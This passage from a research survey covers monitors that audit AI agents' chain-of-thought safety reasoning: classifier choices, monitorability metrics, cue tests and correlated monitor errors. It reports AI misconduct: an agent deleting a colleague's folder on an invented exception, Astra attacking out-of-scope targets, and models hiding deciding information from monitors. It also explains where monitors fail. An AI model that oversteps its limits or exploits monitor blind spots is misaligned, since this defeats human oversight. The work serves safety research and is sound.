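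The rule check has to cover omissions, because an agent can cite the ownership rule correctly but overlook another rule, such as one on keeping financial records for seven years. But a missing citation shouldn't count as a violation, because an agent may follow a rule without citing it. If the chain of thought contains no safety reasoning, the monitor can only compare the action with the specification.

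When the monitor checks facts, it needs to be able to answer "unsupported" as well as "true" or "false". The agent's claim about the owner isn't known to be false, so a monitor limited to "true" and "false" might let it pass. The builder also has to decide how serious an action must be before an unsupported claim is enough to stop it.

In the inference check, the monitor should assume that the agent's facts are true. Even if the owner had abandoned the folder, the specification would still require the owner's agreement, so a monitor that wrongly accepts the claim of abandonment can still catch the error. If the agent instead writes that the owner agreed by email, the inference is sound, and the remaining question is whether the email exists.

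The agent passes the action check because its actions match its mistaken reasoning. This check is meant for cases like that of GPT-6 Astra, which attacked targets it had itself classified as out of scope. It is probably the easiest of the four checks, and the inference check is likely the hardest. The jury that accepted a mistaken account of a memory overflow suggests how difficult it is to spot a bad inference.

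If the monitor answers each question separately, the system can respond differently to each problem. It should check the records or ask the owner about an unsupported fact, but block the action if the model has invented an exception. Separate checks also raise more false alarms. If four checks each wrongly fail 1% of harmless cases, the errors are independent, and any failure raises an alarm, the monitor will flag about 3.9% of harmless cases.

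### A general model with instructions

The quickest monitor to build is a general-purpose model prompted with the checks. It needs no training data, and the builder can change the questions in minutes. Its accuracy depends heavily on the instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Reasoning Shield* when they had models label chains of thought as safe or unsafe. They tried a standard moderation prompt and then their own, which took the model through the user's intent, each step of the reasoning and an overall judgement. They measured F1 for detecting unsafe traces.

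With the structured prompt, GPT-4o's F1 on reasoning from open models rose from 76.0 to 87.8, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 80.8 to 89.0. But Gemma 3's F1 fell from 81.6 to 73.7 on the same reasoning, and from 74.4 to 51.3 on reasoning from commercial models. Breaking an audit into steps is still a good default, but it can make some models worse at monitoring.

Letting the monitor reason before it answers also tends to help. Martin and Roger found that Qwen3 models classified better when they reasoned first than when they answered with a single token. Sampling several answers improved the results further.

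### A model that reads the rules at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a more specialised option. It is a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and comes in two sizes, with 120 and 20 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the model takes a written policy and a piece of content as separate inputs, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict along with its reasoning. Developers can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a conventional safety classifier needs new training because it learns the policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples.

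The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. In some launches, up to 16% of total compute went to safety reasoning. OpenAI recommends the approach when harms are new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, examples are scarce, or a good explanation matters more than speed. Auditing safety reasoning closely fits these conditions, because few developers have thousands of labelled examples of faulty arguments about their own rules.

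OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these accuracy percentages. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests are public sets of moderation examples.

| Model | Internal test, all policies right | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
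| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The internal scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. If a test used five policies and a model's errors on them were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would be about 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the per-policy accuracy is unknown. The comparison with the plain gpt-oss models is more informative. Training on policy labelling added 11 to 14 percentage points where several policies applied together, but only 2 to 4 points on the public sets. A safety specification with many rules is more like the multi-policy tests than the public sets.

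A monitor that must apply every rule in a long specification will often get one wrong. It may do better with only the relevant sections, as long as something other than the acting model selects them. If the acting model selected them, picking the wrong rule would also hide the mistake from the monitor.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks, and that the model takes enough time and compute that running it on all of a platform's content is difficult. More important for a hybrid, OpenAI also warns that the model's chain of thought, which it didn't train directly, may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A developer therefore can't assume the monitor's explanation is accurate, just as the monitor can't assume the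 agent's is. Requiring each alarm to include a word-for-word quotation from the specification would at least make an invented rule easy to spot.

The smaller version may also be easier to hijack. In one test, a user message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its standing instructions. The 20-billion-parameter version resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the plain model. OpenAI measured this in chat, a use it advises against, but the result could still matter for a monitor, which reads text that somebody else controls. OpenAI's figures come from content moderation, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would find a bad inference in another model's reasoning.

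### A classifier trained on reasoning

Existing moderation classifiers did worse on models' reasoning than on their answers in every comparison that Li and colleagues reported. Many developers already run such classifiers on answers, so reusing them on reasoning would be convenient. The test used 800 answers and 800 chains of thought from four commercial models, about half of them unsafe according to three human experts. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the F1 of LlamaGuard-4, Meta's moderation model, was 45.3 on answers and 23.0 on chains of thought. The largest drop was 35.2 points, for the first LlamaGuard on reasoning from Grok-3, and the smallest was 0.2.

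The researchers attribute the drop to the classifiers' training on questions and answers. A chain of thought is much longer than an answer, contains many reversals, and may work out a harmful method halfway through before ending safely. The classifiers tended to label such chains according to their safe endings. However, several classifiers were weak to begin with, so the results partly reflect their quality.

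The group's ReasoningShield is a pair of small classifiers, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Three larger models labelled the training data, 7,000 pairs of a question and a chain of thought, sentence by sentence. The classifiers learned first from the cases on which all three models agreed, then from those on which they disagreed. On reasoning from open models, the 3-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 91.8, against 56.2 for LlamaGuard-4. It reached 81.4 on reasoning from commercial models that were not represented in its training data. It also identifies the risky step in the reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed that it had found the right evidence in 89% of 120 risky traces.

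ReasoningShield's gain over general models is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. With the same structured prompt, GPT-4o came within 4 points of it on the open models' reasoning, and Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than ReasoningShield on the commercial models' reasoning (82.5). ReasoningShield's practical advantage is its small size, since the 1-billion-parameter version runs ten times as fast as Qwen2.5-72B.

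ReasoningShield would be the wrong monitor for the shared drive. It screens for harmful content in ten categories, such as violence and economic harm, and the argument about the abandoned folder contains none. Li and colleagues also exclude agents' misuse of tools from its scope. A trained classifier could learn the four checks, but somebody would first have to collect and label examples of reasoning that fails them.

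Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how hard such specific questions are in *HarmThoughts*. They took 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from ReasoningShield's training data and gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels for its role in the reasoning. For example, "constraint reframing" means recasting a request so that a rule no longer seems to apply, as the agent does with the abandoned folder. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using these as examples.

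Probes that read the models' activations scored above 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones. On all 16 labels, they scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.56, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the labels reached 0.64. A monitor's score on "harmful or safe" is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on the four checks.

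The task was difficult partly because the detectors judged each sentence by itself, whereas Claude saw the whole trace when it labelled a sentence. "This activity is illegal" counts as caution if a refusal follows and as cover if instructions follow. With more context, the detectors might do considerably better. Some general models also failed to return a usable label, often because they refused to process harmful text. A monitor needs a rule for this case, and treating a missing verdict as an alarm is the cautious choice.

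In 70% of the reasoning traces that went on to produce harmful content, the five sentences before the first harmful step contained neither safety language nor a justification. These traces came from open models with incomplete safety training, and models trained with deliberative alignment should write more safety reasoning for a monitor to read. Still, a monitor that checks only for bad justifications would miss cases where the model gives no justification at all.

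Training on a fixed set of labels creates another problem when the rules change. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to recognise requests for harmful cyber activity, then asked them whether the user in similar conversations was French. The models still answered "yes" when the conversation contained a harmful cyber request, although they had answered the new question correctly before the training. They also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation when the prompt asked only about cyberattacks. A monitor with this fault could keep enforcing a repealed rule even after its prompt has been updated with the new one.

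General instruction training after the classification training largely fixed both faults but slightly reduced accuracy. The order matters, since the classification examples, which contribute a single token each, had much less effect when the researchers shuffled the two kinds of data together.

Related data can also make up for some of the missing examples. Training on the cyber task alone gave 75% of the improvement gained by training directly on records of agents taking dangerous actions. A builder with a few hundred labelled cases of faulty safety reasoning could probably add data from related tasks, as long as the monitor then passes a test with a changed specification.

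### Long transcripts

The agent on the shared drive might list ten thousand files before it prepares its first deletion. The line naming the folder's owner could then be far from the command that deletes the folder, and the monitor has to connect the two.

*The Oversight Gap* tests the effect of length by extending transcripts from 2 to 64 turns, with tool calls and results added around the one detail that mattered. For monitors that had both the comparison transcript and the rule, average accuracy declined smoothly as the transcripts grew, but the average was not representative of any of the seven models. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B fell sharply, by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or improved by up to 9. Large models can also fail on long transcripts, as Qwen's 72 billion parameters show. A builder therefore can't rely on published averages and has to test a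 monitor on transcripts as long as the agent will produce.

ReasoningShield also performed well on long inputs, with an F1 of 0.897 on chains of thought of about 10,000 tokens. But length is less of a problem for its task, because a harmful passage is harmful wherever it appears. The monitor can detect the fault on the shared drive only by combining the listing, the rule and the command.

One way around the problem is to cut a transcript into pieces and check each one separately. This improved the older moderation tools in Li and colleagues' tests, although the best of them still reached only 85.3, compared with 92.5 for ReasoningShield. In the shared drive example, cutting up the transcript would separate the owner's name from the delete command, and each piece would look harmless. Linking each command to its origin, as Ben-Levi and colleagues do, could restore the connection. For a deletion,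 the monitor could then read the command, the reasoning just before it and the lines of the listing that name the folder and its owner, and skip the other ten thousand files.

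## Testing how many violations the monitor catches

To measure how many violations the monitor catches, its builder needs cases where someone has established, independently of the monitor, whether the acting model broke a rule. On the shared drive this is fairly easy, because the file permissions show who owned a deleted folder and the owner can say whether they agreed to its deletion.

### Hits, false alarms and rare violations

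Suppose a builder collects 1,000 such cases, of which 100 are violations. The monitor flags 90 of the violations and 45 of the 900 harmless cases. Its true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is 90/100, or 90%. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 45/900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are violations, is 90/135, or 67%.

A monitor can reach a TPR of 100% by flagging everything, or an FPR of zero by flagging nothing. Researchers therefore often multiply the TPR by the true negative rate (TNR), which is 1 − FPR. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this product, called g-mean² because its square root is the geometric mean of the TPR and TNR. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, a coin flip scores 0.25, and the monitor in the example scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

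Tests of moderation models usually report F1, which combines the TPR with precision. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (yongzx, 2026) argues against using F1 to test monitors because it also depends on how often the acting model misbehaves. That frequency matters for deciding whether to trust the model, but it has nothing to do with whether a monitor can check the model. The table shows results for the same monitor, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, on a million actions by each of two hypothetical models.

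| | Model that breaks a rule in 10% of actions | Model that breaks a rule in 0.01% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| g-mean² | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A hybrid will probably resemble the right-hand column, because its in-line safety reasoning should already have prevented most violations. The better the acting model follows its specification, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even with the same monitor. Readers can't tell from the g-mean² of 0.90 that eleven out of twelve alarms are false, so a tester should publish both rates and an estimate of how common violations are.

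Catching every violation (a TPR of 100%) would only raise precision from 8% to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in every 11,000 harmless actions. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is this low would take a test of about 33,000 harmless actions, even if the monitor raised no false alarms.

Published tests are much smaller. The catch rate for Anthropic's Claude Code classifier is based on only 52 real violations, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. At the false-positive rate Anthropic measured, the classifier would wrongly block about 4,000 of every million harmless commands.

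### Planting a cue and measuring its effect

Cases are harder to label when the question is why a model did something. If the agent deletes the folder after the office manager mentions a deadline, nobody can say for certain whether the deadline influenced that particular deletion. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, deals with this by running the model many times with and without a cue in the prompt. The tester measures how much more often the cue leads to a particular behaviour, such as giving the answer the cue suggests. The monitor has to attribute at least that much of the behaviour to the cue.

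Let *p*₁ be the rate of the behaviour with the cue and *p*₀ the rate without it. The smallest share of the behaviour that the cue can account for is

R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If the monitor attributes a share T of the cued behaviour to the cue, its sensitivity is T/R, with a maximum of 1.

In an invented test, the cue is the office manager's statement that she needs 200 gigabytes free by tonight. The agent deletes the colleague's folder in 20 of 100 runs without the cue and in 50 of 100 runs with it. At most 20 of those 50 deletions would have happened anyway, so the deadline caused at least 30 of them, and R is 30/50 = 0.6. The monitor reads the reasoning behind the 50 deletions and attributes 24 of them to the deadline, so T is 24/50 = 0.48. The sensitivity is 0.48/0.6 = 0.80.

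To get the full score, Guan, Wang and colleagues multiply this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one from the cued runs without a deletion and one from the runs without the cue. If those rates are 0.90 and 0.98, the monitor scores 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.75.

The method assumes the best case for the monitor, since it never checks which deletions the monitor flagged. If all 24 flags were on the 30 deletions that the deadline caused, the monitor caught 80% of them. But 20 of the flags could have been on the deletions that would have happened anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 4 of the 30, or 13%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) proved that OpenAI's formula gives only the upper limit of the true detection rate and derived the matching lower limit, (T + R − 1)/R, or zero if that is negative. OpenAI researchers independently published equivalent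 limits in October 2026.

The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to disclose what had influenced it, its score on one kind of cue rose by 12 points using the upper limit and fell by 6 using the lower one. The two limits are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the cue, so a builder can get a single value by choosing cases in which the agent always leaves the folder alone until the deadline appears.

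Weak cues cause a different problem. If a cue raises the rate of an answer from 30% to 31%, R is 1/31, and a monitor that flags one answer in 31 gets perfect sensitivity. Researchers drop such cases, but they don't agree on the cut-off. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes every question on which the cue had any positive effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter test, which used 30 responses with the cue and 30 without it and kept a case only if the 95% confidence interval for the effect lay entirely above zero. With so few responses, even a cue that raised the rate from 20% to 40% would fail this test.

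The Beam developers also used separate responses for choosing the cases and for scoring them. Using the same responses for both would have favored cases in which chance had exaggerated the effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets along with a new filtering step that addresses the same problem. Because a cue that sways one model may not affect another, filtering can leave a tester comparing two models on different questions. When Fu and colleagues compared each model before and after training, they used only cases that qualified both times.

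The cue method tests whether a model discloses an influence, which isn't the same as a violation. OpenAI's suite has two other kinds of test. Process evaluations use problems with known solution paths and measure whether the monitor finds the necessary steps in the reasoning. Outcome-property evaluations measure whether the monitor detects something the tester can establish from the model's output or actions, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution. A model's results on one kind of test don't necessarily carry over to another kind. In a comparison of 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between monitorability and a model's ability to control its own reasoning depended on the kind of evaluation and on what the model had to control.

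The outcome test fits safety reasoning best, because the permissions determine whether a deletion broke the ownership rule. A builder could add a process test in which the monitor looks for the steps the specification requires, which are finding the owner, checking for consent and then deciding. The cue test is most useful for pressures that the agent should ignore under the specification, such as a deadline or the requester's seniority.

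### How the monitor, the inputs and the length affect the score

A monitorability score depends on both the acting model and the monitor. Fu and colleagues had three monitors read the same reasoning, and scored them out of 100 on a version of g-mean² that leaves out the true negative rate for runs without the cue. On reasoning from Qwen3.5-4B, before they trained it, Llama-3.3-70B scored 60, Qwen3-32B scored 69 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 76. On reasoning from Mistral Small 3.2, Llama scored 48, GPT-OSS 46 and Qwen3-32B 43. The largest monitor therefore wasn't always the best, and a builder who tests with one monitor and deploys another can't rely on the score.

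The score also depends on what the monitor sees. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes OpenAI's tests with three monitors. One sees the inputs and the chain of thought, another the inputs and the actions, and the third everything. OpenAI compares their recall, which is informative only if the three raise false alarms at similar rates. The gap between the full monitor and the action-only monitor measures what the reasoning adds. It was large in earlier work by Baker and colleagues, whose monitors caught cheating on coding tasks more effectively when they could read the reasoning. The gap could also be negative, if the agent's explanation leads the monitor to accept an action that it would have flagged without the explanation.

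Training a model to reason more briefly gives the monitor less to read, but does not always make the model harder to monitor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. They then planted cues such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" in medical questions, or included information about the user's views. The trained models acknowledged these influences about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. Where monitorability fell, the drop was related to how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model's, not to its absolute length.

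This offers only limited reassurance about safety reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a single sentence may be enough to admit that a user's suggestion influenced an answer. An argument that goes from a rule through several facts to an action needs more space, and shortening it might remove the faulty step but keep the conclusion. OpenAI's own study found this sort of decline in monitorability on some tasks for which the model came to need less reasoning, although monitorability held up overall through two of the company's training runs.

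Astra's shorter outputs don't fully explain its decline in monitorability. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that even the monitor with access to everything did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "across most output token lengths".

### Whether a person could follow the reasoning

Planting cues and resampling takes a lot of compute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes a check that takes less because it needs only one chain of thought per task. A language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the user could follow the text without help, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. The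 researchers graded only reasoning that led to correct answers on hard problems. On easy problems the model may not need the text, and on problems it gets wrong the text may be poor because the model was confused.

The researchers checked the grader by damaging good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense words cut the legibility score by at least half. Removing reasoning steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. They then graded five reasoning models on science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks. All five scored above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage.

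These are 2025 models, and the measures don't test what matters most for a hybrid. The agent's argument about the abandoned folder is easy to read and contains every step leading to the deletion, so it could get full marks on both scales if the grader ignored the agent's error. Emmons and colleagues say that legibility isn't a measure of correctness, and that neither scale tests whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning or whether the model is trying to evade a monitor.

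Coverage could still be useful as an early warning. A builder can use the grader to check whether, in cases where the agent rightly leaves a folder alone, its reasoning names the owner, the rule and the missing consent. If the reasoning starts to omit these details after an update to the acting model, the monitor has less information to read, even though the agent behaves as well as before. Legibility would help track the terse style that the UK AI Security Institute found in Astra.

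### Influences that never reach the text

Monitoring works better on hard problems, but *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also includes other kinds. It has 1,514 test cases in 19 tasks, each built around a factor that should decide the model's response. Models were more monitorable when they had to reason through that factor in a structured way to produce the response. Closed models were generally less monitorable than open ones, and more capable models were less monitorable than weaker ones.

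Wang and colleagues also told models to leave the deciding information out of their reasoning, or to avoid detection by a monitor. Monitorability fell by up to 30% on some tasks that didn't require structured reasoning about that information. Many safety rules are probably like these tasks, because they take little reasoning to apply.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that monitoring is not always safe on tasks hard enough to need written reasoning. They gave open models patient records with 22 clinical attributes and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. For each attribute, they compared the rate of correct diagnoses with and without it, sampling up to 2,000 chains of thought per version of a case. They used OpenAI's formula for R and counted only cases in which the attribute raised the rate of correct diagnoses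 by more than 8 percentage points.

They also had the models answer without any reasoning. If the correct diagnosis then had a probability below 1%, they counted the chain of thought as necessary, because it couldn't have been justifying an answer the model already had. Among these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never presented either as a reason. A judge model checked whether each chain of thought used the attribute or only repeated it, and the researchers confirmed a sample of its labels by hand.

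The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the diagnosis mostly by steering the model's reasoning along the way, although the model never wrote this influence down. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model could instead have added the influence silently at the end, after writing out the difficult part of the diagnosis. They took reasoning written without the attribute and inserted the attribute only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

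The same could happen to safety reasoning. If the requester is a senior manager, the agent might more readily infer from a folder's last-opened date that its owner has abandoned it. The agent's chain of thought would cite the rule, the date and the inference, but not the manager's rank. A monitor could still object to the inference. But if the rank only led the agent to choose one of two defensible readings of a vague rule, no single chain of thought would contain a mistake, and the monitor could detect the bias only by comparing requests from people of different rank.

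Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to the factor. If so, monitoring would catch a complicated plan to deceive someone more reliably than a slight preference for obliging a manager. Their evidence comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. They also didn't measure false positives, so a model that called every attribute influential would get a perfect score. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* describes nine further tasks on which both human reviewers and leading models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. These tasks were chosen because reading the reasoning fails on them, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

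### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies tests a hybrid of in-line safety reasoning and a monitor, and there still appears to be no published experiment that compares each alone with the two together on the same cases. The most important number would be the monitor's catch rate on the cases that the in-line reasoning got wrong.

A monitor may catch a smaller share of violations when the agent uses safety reasoning. Suppose a tester gives an agent 10,000 tasks in which breaking a rule is tempting. Without safety reasoning, the agent commits 2,000 violations, and a monitor with a TPR of 90% misses 200 of them. With safety reasoning and no monitor, the agent commits 100. If the monitor also caught 90% of these, the hybrid would let only 10 through. But the tester measured the 90% on violations by an agent without safety reasoning, and many of those were probably blatant.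 The remaining 100 may come with a plausible argument that misleads the monitor as well as the agent. If the monitor catches only 40 of them, the hybrid lets 60 through. That is fewer than with the monitor or safety reasoning alone, but six times the 10 expected from the separate results.

The catch rate on the remaining violations could also be higher than 90%. Some of Astra's violations came after it had written that a target was out of scope, and a monitor can spot that kind of contradiction more easily than a bad argument. Without the experiment, a builder can't tell which effect is stronger.

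The test would need four groups, with the monitor present or absent and the acting model using safety reasoning or not. The tester would also have to count the harmless tasks each group blocks or refuses, since any system can prevent more violations by doing less. For example, the training method STAR-1 made Qwen3-8B refuse far more harmless requests, which would not show up in a count of violations alone. Adding a judge that sees only the actions would show whether the monitor's access to the reasoning makes any difference in the cases tested.

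The likely obstacle is collecting enough failures. After its anti-scheming training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases. At that rate, collecting 100 violations would take about 25,000 runs, and a catch rate measured on 100 violations still has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. A tester could get failures faster by inserting faulty arguments into the agent's reasoning, as in the swap test, but these might be easier or harder to spot than the agent's own mistakes. It would be better to use the inserted arguments to develop the monitor and keep naturally occurring failures for the final test.

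### What a tester should publish

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) is a starting point for a checklist. It divides chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions and proposes a disclosure for developers to make about each. The last column of the table adapts these proposals to a hybrid.

| Condition | What Davies and Bearman ask for | What to add for a hybrid |
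|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and complex reasoning needs it | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the architecture | How often the reasoning addresses the safety specification at all |
| People can read it | Average legibility score from 0 to 4, by type of task | Separate scores for the safety reasoning |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Swap test results for the safety argument |
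| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that evade it, and differences between the tested and the deployed system | FPR, expected precision, and the catch rate where the in-line reasoning failed |
| The reasoning adds something to the actions | Detection with actions only, reasoning only and both | The same comparison on violations with a well-argued excuse |

The third condition needs several tests because the text can mislead in different ways. Planting cues can reveal that the model wrote its justification after deciding. Altering or cutting the text shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the text can expose a hidden code, because the model's performance drops if the exact words carried information that an ordinary reader can't see.

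Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' disclosures as full on the last condition and partial on the other four. The companies define and measure these properties differently, so an outsider can't use the figures to rank their models. Good results on one condition don't guarantee good results on the rest. For example, Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its new Gemini 4 Argon as legible but finds the model harder to monitor than its predecessors.

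Davies and Bearman deliberately leave out whether the monitor covers all the relevant activity, but anyone building a monitor has to consider it. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running. A TPR applies only to the actions the monitor reads. If a monitor with a TPR of 90% reads half of an agent's actions, and violations are equally common in the other half, it catches 45% of all violations.

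## Choosing the monitor's base model: mistakes both models make

A monitor's catch rate can be much lower on cases where the in-line reasoning fails than it is overall. The choice of base model may be one reason, because a monitor built from the same base model as the acting model may misjudge the same cases for the same reasons. These shared errors don't require any intent to cooperate, and they are a separate problem from collusion and from leniency towards text that a model recognises as its own.

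OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. Suppose a developer uses gpt-oss as the agent on the shared drive and gpt-oss-safeguard as its monitor. Both have the general knowledge that gpt-oss acquired in pretraining, and the same gaps. If the directory listing gives a folder's owner as "svc-fin02", an account the finance team shares, the agent might mistake this for an automated process and conclude that nobody owns the folder. The monitor might accept the conclusion because it has the same gap.

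The two models may also read an ambiguous rule the same way. The specification protects files that belong to anyone but the requester, which leaves it unclear whether a file that the office manager owns jointly with a colleague may be deleted. If both models take joint ownership as permission to delete and the developer meant the opposite, the monitor won't object. The monitor could also accept the argument that an unopened folder is abandoned, if both models learned from the same texts to treat unused things as free to take.

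The two models should make some different errors because their inputs and later training differ. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard reads the rules in its prompt, so it can correct a rule that the agent misremembers. OpenAI's published accuracy scores aren't enough to determine how much their errors still overlap. Given the scores of the two 120-billion-parameter versions on the company's multi-policy test, both models could fail on the same 21% to 54% of cases.

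### How correlation raises the share of missed violations

Take the cases in which the acting model would break a rule if it did no safety reasoning. Let *p* be the share that its in-line reasoning fails to prevent and *q* the share that the monitor would miss. If the misses are independent, both models fail in *pq* of the cases. If the misses have a correlation coefficient ρ, the share is

P(both miss) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

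The formula follows from the definition of correlation when each miss counts as 1 and each success as 0. If ρ is 0, knowing that one model missed a case doesn't help predict whether the other did, and if ρ is 1, the two models miss exactly the same cases. The figures in the table are invented.

| Monitor | In-line reasoning misses | Monitor misses | ρ | Both miss | In-line failures the monitor catches |
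|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| Same base model | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Weaker, different base model | 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% | 68% |

The monitor with the same base scores as well as the independent one in an ordinary test, but it lets through more than five times as many violations in the combined system. The weaker monitor misses twice as many violations overall, yet the combined system lets through fewer with it than with the shared-base monitor. At a correlation of 0.1, the weaker monitor could miss about 40% of all violations before the combined system let through as many as it does with the shared-base monitor.

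As the acting model improves, the same correlation between the two models' mistakes also makes the monitor miss a larger share of the remaining violations. If the in-line reasoning misses only 1% of violations and the monitor misses 10% overall, a correlation of 0.1 makes the monitor miss 40% of those the in-line reasoning missed. These few violations were hard for the acting model, and even a slight similarity between the models makes them hard for the monitor too.

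The formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for measuring it. When the in-line reasoning works, no violation occurs, so running the hybrid can't show which violations the monitor would have missed in those cases. A tester can measure the last column of the table directly by collecting the acting model's failures and counting how many the monitor flags. The formula also ignores false alarms, and a weaker monitor may raise more of them.

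### Judges and the models they resemble

No published study measures ρ for a hybrid. The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with the problem of measuring similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

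κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more often than unrelated models with the same accuracy would. With four answer options, two unrelated models at 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 81.3%, of questions. If the two models agree on 90% instead, κ is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to every option, not just its first choice.

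Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The more closely a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble an accurate judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

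A judge with no answer key can produce this pattern without any favouritism. It marks an answer correct when it would have given the same one, so it accepts other models' wrong answers when they match its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reproduced the effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading the rest. Each such key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, often most strongly for models from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. A weak monitor of a strong acting model could therefore miss violations where the two share an error and raise false alarms where only the acting model is right.

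The gain from checking is a more practical measure than a judge's score. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models solved and checked problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. The paper defines a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of all answers are correct and 75% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself.

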